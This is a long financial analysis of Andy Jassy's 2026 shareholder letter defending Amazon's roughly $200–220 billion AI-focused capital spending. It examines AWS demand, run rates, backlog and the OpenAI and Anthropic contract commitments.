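# Jassy's defense of Amazon's $200 billion capital spending plan for 2026

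## The $200 billion plan and the April 2026 letter

Amazon is an American company that runs online stores, a delivery network, an advertising business and Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other organizations. In 2025 AWS brought in $128.7 billion of Amazon's $716.9 billion in sales and more than half of the company's operating income. On 9 April 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, used his annual letter to shareholders to defend a plan to spend about $200 billion that year on long-lived assets, mostly data centers, servers and chips for artificial intelligence. Amazon has since raised the figure to about $220 billion. Jassy had to justify the plan because even the original sum was well above the cash the whole company had generated from its operations in 2025.

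### Capex, run rate and free cash flow

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, power equipment, servers and chips. Amazon (2026) reported capex of $131.8 billion for 2025 in the results it released on 5 February.

In the letter, Jassy cites a $142 billion run rate for AWS. A run rate scales revenue from a recent period up to a full year, and this one is AWS's $35.6 billion in sales from the last quarter of 2025 multiplied by four. When a business is growing, its run rate is higher than its revenue for the past year, but it is not a forecast of revenue over the next twelve months.

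Free cash flow is cash from operations minus purchases of property and equipment, net of sale proceeds and incentives. In 2025 Amazon generated $139.5 billion in cash from operations and spent $128.3 billion on net purchases, which left free cash flow of $11.2 billion. With $200 billion of capital spending in 2026, cash from operations would have to grow by more than 40 percent in a year to keep free cash flow from turning negative.

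### From $83 billion to $220 billion

Amazon's capital spending for 2025 is reported as either $131.8 billion or $128 billion, and both figures are correct. The larger is everything Amazon paid for property and equipment. The smaller subtracts the $3.5 billion it received from property sales and incentives. *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026), an AP article published by ABC News, uses the smaller figure.

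| Year | Gross purchases | Sale proceeds and incentives | Net purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $83.0 billion | $5.3 billion | $77.7 billion |
| 2025 | $131.8 billion | $3.5 billion | $128.3 billion |
| 2026, plan in February | – | – | about $200 billion |
| 2026, plan since July | – | – | about $220 billion |

The 2026 plan should be compared with the smaller, net figure for 2025, because management counts spending that way. In October 2025 it reported "cash CapEx" of $89.9 billion for the first nine months of the year, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). That matches net purchases for those months, while gross purchases were $92.3 billion. Jassy used the same term in July 2026, when he told analysts to expect "approximately $220 billion in cash CapEx", according to Fierce Network's *Amazon's AI infrastructure bill just got $20B bigger*. On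 this basis, the February plan was a 56 percent increase over 2025, and the current plan is a 71 percent increase.

The word "cash" also limits the figure to what Amazon pays within the year. It excludes equipment that Amazon has received but not yet paid for, and equipment on finance leases. In 2025 the unpaid amount grew by $10.2 billion and new finance leases added $2.9 billion. Including both brings the total Amazon acquired that year to about $145 billion.

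Amazon raised its estimate of 2025 capital spending from $118 billion to $125 billion during that year, as Outlook Business' *Amazon Beats Street View in Q3 Earnings* reported, and then spent slightly more. Management said in October 2025 that the 2026 figure would be higher again, but the $200 billion plan announced on 5 February 2026 was larger than analysts had expected. Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026) gives their expectation as about $150 billion and CRN's *Amazon Q4 Earnings* gives it as $160 billion, presumably because the two outlets drew on different sets of forecasts. The plan exceeded these estimates by a quarter to a third, and Amazon's shares fell. On the call with analysts that day, Jassy denied that the plan was "some sort of quixotic top-line grab", meaning revenue growth for its own sake, and said he expected strong returns.

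Amazon kept its 2026 spending plan at $200 billion in April, the month of the letter, and raised it to $220 billion on 30 July. Jassy attributed the increase to the price of memory chips, which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as vital components of AI servers. If higher memory prices explain the extra $20 billion, Amazon is paying about 10 percent more for roughly the data centers it had already planned, and the return on each dollar will fall unless AWS can charge its customers more. In *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, Gerut (2026) reports that Jassy told investors even the higher amount would leave Amazon short of capacity in 2026, and probably in 2027.

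On 29 October the company kept the estimate at about $220 billion. Its chief financial officer, Brian Olsavsky, said spending would rise significantly in 2027, according to *盘后股价下跌超7%，亚马逊高额资本支出“吓坏”华尔街* (陆, 2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. He gave no number for 2027.

The $220 billion figure may be too low. The third-quarter results that Amazon (2026) released the same day show that net purchases over the previous twelve months were $94.8 billion higher than a year earlier, which puts them at about $210.7 billion. Subtracting the last quarter of 2025 leaves about $172 billion for the first nine months of 2026. To finish the year at $220 billion, Amazon would therefore spend about $48 billion in the fourth quarter, down from $75.9 billion in the third. A drop of that size is possible because payments for buildings and chips are uneven. But if fourth-quarter spending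 is similar to the third quarter's, the year's total will be closer to $250 billion.

### What the money buys

Jassy told analysts on a February call that the $200 billion was "predominantly" for AWS, Amazon's cloud unit, and that most of the AWS share was for AI, Bloomberg reported. The rest of the AWS share pays for what the company calls core workloads, the storage, databases and computing that customers rented long before the AI boom. Jassy said on the same call that these workloads were growing faster than Amazon had anticipated, according to GeekWire. AWS is spending the money on land, power, buildings, chips, servers and networking gear.

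The rest of the money goes to robotics and low-Earth-orbit satellites, which Jassy's February statement named alongside AI and chips, and to the warehouses and other sites of the delivery network. According to the letter, Amazon has more than one million robots in its fulfillment centers. It has launched over 200 satellites for an internet service called Amazon Leo, with a few thousand more to come, and has committed over $4 billion to faster delivery in rural areas. Much of that money was spent before 2026 or will be spent later, so these figures can't be added up to calculate the projects' share of the 2026 budget.

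Jassy put no dollar figure on the split in either the February statement or the letter, but the balance sheet allows a rough check. According to Gerut, AWS's property and equipment rose from $190 billion at the end of 2025 to $223 billion three months later, an increase of $33 billion. Amazon as a whole spent about $43 billion on capex in that quarter. These figures fit with "predominantly", though the comparison is imperfect because balance-sheet values come after depreciation (the yearly accounting charge that spreads an asset's cost over its expected useful life) and include equipment that Amazon has not yet paid for.

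Amazon's $200 billion is hard to compare with other companies' capital spending because it also covers warehouses, robots and satellites. In February, GeekWire noted, Google expected to spend as much as $185 billion in 2026 and Meta as much as $135 billion, while Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in its latest quarter. Amazon's AI budget may not be the largest of the group, since none of the others has a parcel network to build. If a fifth of Amazon's total went to warehouses, robots and satellites, a share invented here for illustration, AWS would get $160 billion, which is less than the top of Google's range. Combined totals have the same problem. *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* (Herrera, 2026) puts the 2026 capex of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta at more than $700 billion, which is a better measure of how much these companies are building than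 of how much they are spending on AI.

### What Jassy argues

Jassy defends the spending in one section in the middle of the letter that Amazon published on 9 April. He advises companies to bet big once they have identified an unusually large shift. He grants that deciding which shifts are that large takes judgment and that "reasonable people can disagree," and he expects a sudden jump in investment to invite scrutiny. Most of the letter is about grocery delivery, drones, the Alexa assistant, and the general theme that progress rarely follows a straight line.

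Before defending the plan, Jassy recalls that AWS once grew so fast that its capital spending weighed on free cash flow. At a planning review in 2014, a senior leader asked why Amazon was in the business at all, but AWS went on to become the company's main source of profit. The precedent is fair, since shareholders now worry about the same pressure on free cash flow. However, one success doesn't show how often such investments succeed, and the sums in 2014 were far smaller. AWS's revenue that year was $4.6 billion, according to an earlier letter by Jassy.

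Jassy then answers three questions from the public debate: whether AI is over-hyped, whether there is a bubble, and whether the margins and return on invested capital (ROIC) will be appealing. His answers are "no, no, and yes", with the qualifier "at least for Amazon". ROIC is yearly after-tax operating profit divided by the capital used to produce it.

The qualifier limits Jassy's claim to Amazon. People who talk about an AI bubble usually mean that the industry as a whole is building too many data centers for customers who may never pay enough, and Jassy does not deny that. He could be right about Amazon even if half of its competitors lose their money. But he cannot easily separate Amazon's fortunes from those of its customers, because some of the largest buyers of AWS capacity are AI companies that depend on investors' enthusiasm.

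He supports the three answers with six numbered claims, which he calls "truths that are hard to debate":

- People have taken up AI faster than any earlier technology.
- Companies are choosing AWS for their AI work, and AWS's AI revenue had reached a run rate of over $15 billion by the first quarter of 2026.
- AWS could be growing even faster, because it monetizes new capacity (starts billing customers for it) as fast as it can install it, and still has to turn demand away.
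- Amazon's own chips, chiefly Trainium for AI and Graviton for general computing, already have a run rate above $20 billion and will make AWS cheaper to run.
- AWS pays for capacity 6 to 24 months before it can bill for it, so fast growth depresses free cash flow at first and raises it later.
- Customers have already made commitments for "a substantial portion" of the AWS capex planned for 2026.

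Jassy's claims about adoption, AWS's AI sales and scarce capacity describe demand in early 2026. The customer commitments extend some of that demand into 2027 and 2028, when he expects much of the 2026 spending to bring in revenue. The claims about chips concern costs and margins. The claim about the timing of cash mainly explains why free cash flow would look poor for a couple of years even if the investment were sound. Free cash flow would look just as poor in those years if the investment were a mistake, so it can't show during that time whether the plan is a good one.

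Jassy never says what return would count as appealing. At 15 percent, a figure used here for illustration and not Amazon's target, $200 billion of capital would have to earn $30 billion a year after tax and depreciation. AWS earned $45.6 billion before tax in 2025 on everything it had built since it began. One year's budget would therefore have to add about two-thirds as much profit again, or more once tax is included. AWS is growing quickly, so that may well happen, but the standard is demanding, and the six claims together do not show that Amazon will meet it.

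Jassy concludes that Amazon is willing to make large investments and accept weak free cash flow in the short term in exchange for a substantial surplus in the medium to long term. He calls AI "a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity" and lists AWS's advantages: the widest range of services, the strongest security and reliability, the largest share of customers and revenue, and a chips business that could become a new pillar of the company. The sentence that drew the most attention was "We're not going to be conservative in how we play this." Jassy writes that Amazon is "investing to be the meaningful leader" and promises that its future business, operating income and free cash flow "will be much larger because of it."

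Jassy's letter a year earlier defended that year's plan of about $100 billion in similar terms but did not state the figure.

Several pages later, in a list of lessons about company culture, Jassy allows that a company making a bet of this kind may invest "a little more than needed", and says that this is better than missing much of the gain by "cutting it too fine". He is claiming that building too much is a smaller mistake than building too little, and the whole plan depends on that claim. With demand this uncertain, nobody can pick exactly the right amount, and "not conservative" would be a strange policy if the two mistakes were equally bad. The claim is probably true for a small excess while customers are waiting for capacity, since AWS could use up the surplus by building less the following year. It is much less clear for a large excess, so Jassy's argument depends on the excess being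 only "a little".

Jassy adds that a company should correct its course quickly when it learns something new. In the previous letter, he distinguished two-way doors, decisions that a company can easily reverse, from one-way doors, which it cannot. Amazon's budget for next year is mostly a two-way door, but building a data center and filling it with AI chips is much closer to a one-way door.

### The argument as premises and a conclusion

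Jassy's six claims overlap, and they don't include the point about the cost of errors. He also treats the absence of a bubble as a conclusion from those claims, but the case for spending needs it as a separate step, because the assets must keep earning long after the current rush. The argument can therefore be rearranged as follows.

1. Demand for AI computing is real and growing fast, and AWS can sell all the capacity it installs.
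2. Customer commitments already cover a substantial portion of AWS's 2026 capex, which makes the revenue from it predictable.
3. Amazon's own chips lower the cost of that capacity and raise the margin on it.
4. AWS pays for capacity well before it can bill for it, so weak free cash flow during fast growth is no sign of a poor investment.
5. AI is neither over-hyped nor in a bubble, at least for Amazon, so demand will last long enough for the assets to pay for themselves.
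6. Building somewhat too much would cost Amazon less than building too little.

Jassy concludes that Amazon should invest about $200 billion in 2026 and accept weak free cash flow for now, because the investment will earn an appealing return on invested capital and greatly increase the company's later profits and free cash flow.

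## Whether the demand for AI computing is real

Jassy's first premise is that people and companies are adopting AI faster than any earlier technology, and that AWS could sell more computing than it can build. Amazon needs both to be true, because companies can build too much capacity even for a popular technology.

### The evidence in the letter

Jassy's first example of rapid adoption is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in November 2022. According to Amazon's letter, ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users within two months, a quarter of the time TikTok took and a fifteenth of the time Instagram took, and by April more than 900 million people were using it each week. However, most of those users pay nothing. They could also use ChatGPT on phones and browsers they already had, so trying it took only a minute or two.

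Revenue is better evidence of demand. Jassy cites reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, each had a revenue run rate approaching $30 billion in April. Anthropic's had been $9 billion in December and $19 billion in March, according to Finviz's *Anthropic's AI Boom Could Mean Big Money For Amazon's AWS* (2026). Customers are clearly paying large and fast-growing amounts for AI. But both companies still rely on investors, so they can spend more at AWS than their own customers pay them.

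Jassy also compares AI with electricity, which he says took 40 years to mature after Edison opened the first commercial power station in 1882. AI, he writes, "appears to be moving ten times faster". Taken literally, that means AI would mature about four years after ChatGPT's release, or roughly now. But on the July 2026 earnings call, Jassy said that most companies' existing production software did not yet make wide use of AI, according to StatementDog's transcript, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). People have tried AI very quickly, but companies are rebuilding their operations around it much more slowly, and Amazon needs them to do so to fill its data centers for decades.

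For the second part of the premise, Jassy cites AWS's own capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, a unit data center companies use to describe size by power capacity. AWS added 3.9 GW in 2025 and expects to double its total power by the end of 2027. Its previous doubling took about three years, from 2022 to late 2025, according to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*.

Jassy adds that two large customers asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 Graviton capacity, and that AWS had to refuse. It is hard to tell how much demand these requests reflect, because customers who expect a shortage have a reason to ask for more than they need and to ask several suppliers at once. AWS also didn't have to find out whether either customer would have paid for everything it requested.

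### The $15 billion run rate

Jassy's main figure for AI demand at AWS is an AI revenue run rate of over $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026. He cites a run rate of $142 billion for all of AWS, but that figure is from the previous quarter. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives AWS's first-quarter run rate as $150 billion, which makes the AI share about 10 percent. The rest still came from ordinary cloud computing when Jassy wrote the letter, although most of AWS's new spending was for AI.

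The same $15 billion in AI revenue is 7.5 percent of the $200 billion plan. The ratio gives a sense of how much AI revenue still has to grow, but it is not a rate of return. The $15 billion came from capacity AWS had paid for earlier, and AWS will bill for much of the 2026 capacity in 2027 and 2028.

It is unclear what Amazon counts as AI revenue. Amazon does not define the term where it reports the figure in the letter or in its second-quarter results, released on 30 July (Amazon, 2026). The figure presumably includes revenue from renting out AI chips and from Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use models from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. But when a customer pays for Claude through Bedrock, Amazon could count the full price or only the part it keeps after paying Anthropic. It is also unclear how Amazon treats software such as its coding agent, Kiro.

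Jassy's remarks on the July call suggest the definition is fairly narrow in one respect. He divided AWS into AI and "core", and said AI growth drives core because AI agents and some stages of training do much of their work on ordinary processors. If Amazon counts that work as core, the AI figure understates how much of AWS's revenue depends on AI. That would make AI demand look stronger, but AWS would also have more to lose if the demand weakened.

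Jassy compares the $15 billion with AWS's early years. Three years after its commercial launch, AWS had a run rate of $58 million, and three years into the AI boom its AI revenue was "nearly 260 times larger" ($15 billion divided by $58 million is about 259). But AWS had to create a market when it started. It sold mostly to start-ups, for small sums, while pundits predicted that large companies and governments would never use the cloud for anything important. Its AI business began with a sales force, data centers around the world and customers who already kept their data there. A new product sold to existing customers should grow much faster than a new business in a new market, and almost any large product's revenue would be an impressive multiple of $58 million.

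Jassy's comparison also leaves out how much capital AWS spent in each period. AWS has spent far more on AI chips than it spent on its first servers, and revenue 260 times larger would be a poor result if it took 1,000 times as much capital. Without the capital figures, an investor can't use the multiple to judge the return.

### Growth since the letter

AWS's results since April are much stronger evidence of demand than anything in the letter. Amazon reported that AWS grew 20.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and the growth rate has risen every quarter since.

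| Quarter | AWS sales | Growth on a year earlier | Run rate | Increase on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.0 billion | 20.2% | $132 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Q4 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | $142 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28% | $150 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $42.2 billion | 36.7% | $169 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39.3% | $184 billion | $3.8 billion |

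AWS's sales growth sped up for the sixth quarter in a row in the third quarter of 2026, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Quarter-over-quarter growth, however, slowed from 12 percent in the second quarter to 9 percent in the third. One slower quarter is not enough to show a trend, because AWS's sales jump when large blocks of capacity open. Growth of 9 percent a quarter still compounds to about 41 percent a year.

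AI revenue grew faster than the rest of AWS. In the second quarter its run rate passed $25 billion, about 15 percent of AWS, and was growing by triple-digit percentages a year. Jassy gave the AI run rate in his statement with the July results but not in his statement with the October ones. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that he said in October that inference, running a trained model to answer requests, accounts for "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue. This is encouraging for Amazon because inference comes from people using AI now, whereas companies train models in the hope that people will use them later. However, some current users are on free plans that AI companies pay for.

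AWS's profits also suggest that its new capacity is in use. An idle data center adds depreciation and power costs but no revenue, so a large amount of unused capacity would lower the operating margin. Amazon reported that AWS's margin rose to about 39 percent in the third quarter, from about 35 percent a year earlier, on operating income of $17.8 billion. The margin reflects only capacity already in service, so it can't show whether there is a surplus among the data centers still under construction.

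Jassy says that most of the capacity due to open over the next year already has buyers. In an October podcast interview, he said AWS had sold all of its capacity for 2026, most of it for 2027 and "a good chunk" for 2028, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says* (2026). AWS holds some capacity back for customers who rent without a long contract. Jassy also told analysts that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or about 2.25 million a year, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast.

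All these statements about the shortage come from Amazon's management, which has an interest in making its spending look necessary. The growth of Amazon's competitors gives them some outside support. CRN, which published Millward's report, put sales growth at Google Cloud at 103 percent, and Yicai, which published 陆's, put growth at Microsoft's Azure at 48 percent. These figures make it hard to argue that Amazon invented the demand. They give less support to Jassy's other claim, that companies are choosing AWS for AI, because AWS is growing more slowly than either rival, although its larger base lowers its percentage.

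### Prices after the shortage

A shortage means that buyers want more than sellers can supply at the current price. But Amazon's data centers have to earn money for decades and its chips for five or six years, and in that time Google, Microsoft and others will open the capacity they are building now. If supply catches up, customers can bargain for lower prices, and AWS could earn a poor return on its expensive equipment even if its data centers are full.

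Better chips push down the price of computing even without a surplus. Amazon says its latest AI chip offers 30 to 40 percent better price-performance than the previous one. If Amazon passed all of that gain on to customers, the older chip would have to be 23 to 29 percent cheaper to offer the same value. Long contracts delay the effect, and Jassy said in July that most new AI capacity was going to customers on terms of at least five years. But AWS is still exposed to falling prices on the capacity it rents out by the hour, and on the rest once the contracts end.

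Prices may already be falling, based on Amazon's October figures. The number of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that Bedrock processed grew nearly 17-fold in a year, while Fortune 500 companies' spending on Bedrock grew nearly sevenfold. If both figures covered the same customers, the average price per token would have fallen by almost 60 percent. But they cover different groups, and customers may also have moved to cheaper models, so the true fall could be quite different. Falling prices need not hurt Amazon if its costs fall as quickly and customers respond by using far more AI, as they have so far. But Amazon has to assume that this will continue, and today's shortage doesn't prove that it will.

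### How much depends on a few AI laboratories

OpenAI has committed to spending $100 billion at AWS over eight years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy highlights AI growth in annual shareholder letter* (2026). Anthropic has committed to spending more than $100 billion over ten years, according to Burke's *Is Anthropic’s $100 Billion Pact for AWS Silicon a Bargain* (2026). Anthropic's agreement covers up to 5 GW, more power than AWS added for all of its customers in 2025.

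Amazon reports AI revenue as a single number, so outsiders have to estimate the AI laboratories' share. An analyst cited by Finviz calculated that Anthropic alone could add as much as $1 billion to AWS's sales between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, assuming AWS would get about half of Anthropic's training budget. AWS's sales rose by $2.0 billion, more than twice the $900 million the analyst had expected. If the estimate for Anthropic was right, that one customer accounted for up to about half of the increase.

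SemiAnalysis (2026), a research firm that models the economics of chips and data centers, attributes a 2.13-point rise in AWS's operating margin in early 2026 mainly to customers' spending on Claude through Bedrock. AWS depends on Anthropic differently here than when Anthropic rents chips to train a model and has to find the money itself. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock pays for that use, and could switch to another model on the same service if Claude fell behind. Amazon said in July that hundreds of thousands of customers use Bedrock and that they spent more in the second quarter than in all earlier quarters combined. The laboratories' importance to AWS therefore partly reflects demand from a much wider group of companies.

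The wider group may still be paying for very few products. Anthropic and OpenAI receive 89 percent of AI start-ups' revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI's Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. A setback at either company would affect AWS through that company's own purchases of computing and, at least for a time, through its customers.

Jassy acknowledged the imbalance on the July call. He described demand for AI as a barbell, with AI laboratories and a few very successful applications at one end, and companies using AI to save money on tasks like customer service and fraud detection at the other. The middle is the software that companies already run their businesses on, most of which makes little use of AI. Jassy expects the middle to become the largest part of the market, but he said he did not know whether it would grow as fast as demand from the laboratories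 has. This is the most important uncertainty in the case for demand, because the laboratories can fill the data centers that AWS is opening now but can't keep growing at this pace for long unless other companies buy what they make.

### Whether AI brings other business with it

Jassy replies that AI also increases demand for ordinary cloud services. An AI agent that handles an insurance claim has to look up records, run programs and save its results, which uses processors, storage and databases. Companies also prefer to run AI close to the data it needs, and many already keep that data at AWS. Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, said in July that customers who invest in AI also spend more on core services, but did not say how much more.

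Amazon doesn't publish a growth rate for core services, but its other figures allow an estimate. AWS's total run rate was about $123 billion in the second quarter of 2025. AI revenue grew by a triple-digit percentage over the following year to about $25 billion, so it must have started between $2 billion and $12.5 billion. Without AI, AWS's run rate rose from between $111 billion and $121 billion to about $144 billion, an increase of 19 to 30 percent. Even the bottom of that range is close to AWS's overall growth rate in the third quarter of 2025, so core services are growing well even without AI.

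The latest quarterly change supports the same conclusion. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, AWS's run rate rose by about $18 billion, of which AI accounted for about $10 billion and core for around $8 billion. The split is approximate because both AI run rates are rounded ("over" $15 billion and "over" $25 billion).

It is unclear how much of the core growth AI has caused. On the same call, Jassy also attributed the growth to more companies moving their systems out of their own buildings and into the cloud, which would support AWS even if AI disappointed. His main examples of AI work on ordinary processors are agents and reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model improves through trial and reward. The AI laboratories do a great deal of both, so if they cut back, AWS could lose some of its core revenue as well as AI revenue.

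Demand for AWS's core services protects part of the investment. If AI customers left, AWS could use the land, buildings and power connections for databases and storage, but not the specialized AI chips, which are poorly suited to most ordinary computing.

### The forecasts of 40 percent and $1 trillion

In October Jassy went well beyond the letter, forecasting that AWS would grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and could reach $1 trillion in yearly revenue within 5 to 10 years. In July he had said only that it might get there "in time". *Andy Jassy's prediction* (Bishop, 2026) reports that no company has ever had revenue of $1 trillion, and that Jassy thinks Amazon's stores could also reach that level in the same period.

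If AWS grows as fast in the fourth quarter of 2026 as it did in the third, its sales for the year will be about $175 billion. The forecast of 40 percent growth in each of the following two years would bring sales to about $344 billion in 2028. Amazon plans to double its power capacity between the end of 2025 and the end of 2027, or 41 percent growth a year, so AWS could meet the 2027 forecast while earning about as much from each gigawatt as it does now. AWS has already sold most of that year's capacity, so its main risk in 2027 is late construction. The 2028 forecast is less secure because AWS has sold only part of that year's capacity and would have to add much more than Amazon currently plans.

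The $1 trillion forecast covers a very wide range of outcomes. From its current run rate of $184 billion, AWS would need to grow by about 40 percent a year to get there in five years, but by only 18 percent a year to get there in ten. AWS has grown at rates like these before, averaging about 35 percent a year between 2014 and 2025, but it was far smaller when that period began. If it meets the forecasts for 2027 and 2028, it would need to grow by 43 percent a year for three more years to reach $1 trillion in 2031, or by 14 percent a year for eight more to reach it in 2036. Reaching it in 2036 is plausible, but reaching it in 2031 would require growth to speed up at a size where it usually slows.

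Jassy supports his optimism with an estimate that 85 percent of the world's spending on information technology still goes to systems on companies' own premises, and he expects that proportion to flip in 10 to 20 years. If the cloud's share rose from 15 to 85 percent while total spending and AWS's share of the cloud market stayed the same, AWS's revenue would grow 5.7-fold, to slightly over $1 trillion. But that growth would take twice as long as his forecast allows. The rest of the growth he forecasts would have to come from an increase in total spending, much of it presumably on AI.

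Power capacity provides another rough check. AWS added 3.9 GW in 2025, and its revenue run rate rose by about $28 billion, or roughly $7 billion for each new gigawatt. At that rate, raising the run rate from $184 billion to $1 trillion would take more than 110 GW of new capacity, which is about 12 GW a year for ten years or 23 GW a year for five. AWS would need less if better chips raised revenue per gigawatt, and more if competition lowered prices.

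## What customer commitments do and do not guarantee

Strong demand in 2026 would not help Amazon much if its customers left before the data centers had paid for themselves. Jassy's second premise, in his published letter, is that customer commitments already cover "a substantial portion" of AWS's 2026 capex, so the company is not investing "on a hunch". He names only OpenAI and says that several other agreements are either completed but unannounced or "deep in process".

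Jassy doesn't say what percentage of AWS's capital spending customer commitments cover, and "a substantial portion" could mean a third or nine-tenths. If AWS's part of the plan were $160 billion, as in the earlier illustration, coverage of a third would leave about $107 billion of capacity without a committed customer, and coverage of nine-tenths would leave $16 billion. Jassy also doesn't explain how Amazon matches commitments to capital spending. Customers promise to buy services, so Amazon has to estimate how much of a year's construction each contract will fill.

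### How a contract becomes revenue

A customer commitment is a contractual promise to buy a stated amount of service over a stated period. Backlog is the value of contracted services that the seller has not yet delivered and counted as revenue. Thurrott's *Amazon CEO Tries to Explain $200 Billion in AI Spending to Shareholders* objects that a commitment is "just a promise and not booked revenues". That is correct as accounting, but a legally enforceable promise is worth more than a sales forecast, and how much more depends on the terms.

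Suppose a customer commits to spend $10 billion on computing over five years. AWS's backlog immediately rises by $10 billion, but its revenue doesn't change. According to Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements*, AWS records most revenue when the customer uses the service, and spreads it evenly over the term when it has sold a fixed quantity for a fixed period. If the customer uses $1 billion of services in the first year, AWS moves $1 billion from backlog to revenue, leaving $9 billion in backlog. If the data center needed to provide those services opens a year late, AWS also records the revenue late.

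Under a minimum-purchase term, a customer that uses less than it promised pays the difference, known as a true-up, and AWS still receives the full $10 billion. A large contract may guarantee very little if it has no minimum or is easy to cancel. Willison (2026) quotes an example from SpaceX's filing for a stock market listing. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, or about $45 billion in total, but either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so at any time SpaceX can count on only about the next $4 billion.

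Amazon discloses its backlog every quarter. According to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, the backlog was about $364 billion on 31 March. That figure relates mainly to AWS and includes only contracts with original terms of more than a year. The contracts had an average of 5.5 years left to run, weighted by size. The timing of the revenue depends on how much customers use and on whether Amazon delivers, and some of it may arrive after a contract's original end date.

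Spread evenly over 5.5 years, the $364 billion backlog comes to about $66 billion a year, less than half of AWS's $150 billion run rate at the time. AWS still relied on renewals, short contracts and pay-as-you-go customers for most of its revenue. It has always worked this way, which isn't a weakness in itself, but it means that even a very large backlog leaves much of AWS's future revenue uncommitted.

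Customers have also paid for very little of the backlog in advance. Amazon records prepayments as unearned revenue, which includes Prime memberships as well as AWS services. Unearned revenue rose from $25.0 billion at the end of 2025 to about $25.3 billion three months later, while the backlog grew by $120 billion.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's commitment is the larger of the two that Amazon has made public. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract. The addition averages $12.5 billion a year. Amazon's filing doesn't state whether OpenAI must pay for capacity it doesn't use, so investors can't judge how firm the commitment is.

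Anthropic's terms are clearer because the company has filed to go public. Herrera reported that, according to the IPO filing, Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion from May 2026 through April 2036 regardless of how much it uses, an average of $11 billion a year. According to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, an amended filing in November added that Anthropic must make up any shortfall and can't cancel unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic's contract with Microsoft is looser, since Anthropic can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

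Both contracts also impose obligations on Amazon about the performance of AWS's own chips, though Amazon doesn't disclose what it would owe if the chips fell short.

OpenAI's new commitment and Anthropic's minimum commitment together average $23.5 billion a year, about 11 percent of the $220 billion that Amazon plans to spend in 2026. Spreading OpenAI's older $38 billion commitment over the same eight years would raise the average to about $28 billion, or 13 percent. These percentages compare one year of revenue with the cost of assets that will earn revenue for many years, so they would look small even if the contracts filled a large part of the new capacity.

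A better test is how much construction the contracts require. In 2025 Amazon spent a net $128.3 billion on capex while AWS's annual revenue run rate rose by $28 billion, or about $4.60 of capex for each new dollar of yearly revenue. The ratio is crude because the spending includes warehouses and much of the new capacity was not yet producing revenue. At that rate, OpenAI's new contract would need about $57 billion of capex and Anthropic's about $50 billion, together roughly half of the 2026 plan, but AWS will spread the work over several years. Jassy's "substantial portion" is therefore believable, provided that the unannounced agreements are large or that AWS is building much of the capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic early.

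The commitments guarantee revenue, but AWS still has to pay for power, staff and repairs out of it. It will also have to replace the first chips it installs for Anthropic, which will probably wear out or become obsolete well before 2036. Data center buildings last more than 30 years, and neither contract will be in force for most of that time.

Anthropic's minimum may also cover much less than the capacity AWS builds for it. At the earlier estimate of $7 billion in yearly revenue per gigawatt, the full 5 GW in the agreement would bring in $35 billion a year if AWS built all of it. Anthropic's guaranteed minimum would average less than a third of that.

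Anthropic will probably want more than the minimum. Its computing and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the third quarter, according to Sean, a rate of about $39 billion a year across all suppliers. But it can choose where to buy the extra capacity. It has promised Google at least $121.3 billion through July 2033, more than it has promised Amazon and over a shorter period.

### How much of the backlog comes from two customers

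AWS's backlog more than doubled in the first nine months of 2026. It was $244 billion at the end of 2025, according to CRN's *Andy Jassy On AWS’ $244B Backlog, Trainium4 And AI Chips Strategy*, and $496 billion at the end of June, according to Chen's *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027* (2026). 鲍 reported that it had reached $578 billion by the end of September.

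| End of quarter | Backlog | Increase | Laboratory contract signed in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $244 billion | – | – |
| Q1 2026 | $364 billion | $120 billion | OpenAI, $100 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $496 billion | $132 billion | Anthropic, at least $110 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $578 billion | $82 billion | OpenAI, amount not disclosed |

The increases are net of the services AWS delivered under older contracts, so customers signed new commitments worth more than these amounts. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the growth in the first half of the year. The backlog would have grown by about $20 billion in the first quarter without OpenAI's new contract, and by about $22 billion in the second without Anthropic's. The $22 billion estimate may be too low, because Anthropic's deal amended an earlier one and may have replaced commitments that Amazon had already counted.

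OpenAI's $138 billion and Anthropic's $110 billion add up to $248 billion, or 43 percent of the backlog at the end of September. The true share is probably a little lower, since AWS has already delivered part of both contracts. It could also be higher, because Amazon's third-quarter results list OpenAI among the customers that signed new AWS agreements but give no amounts.

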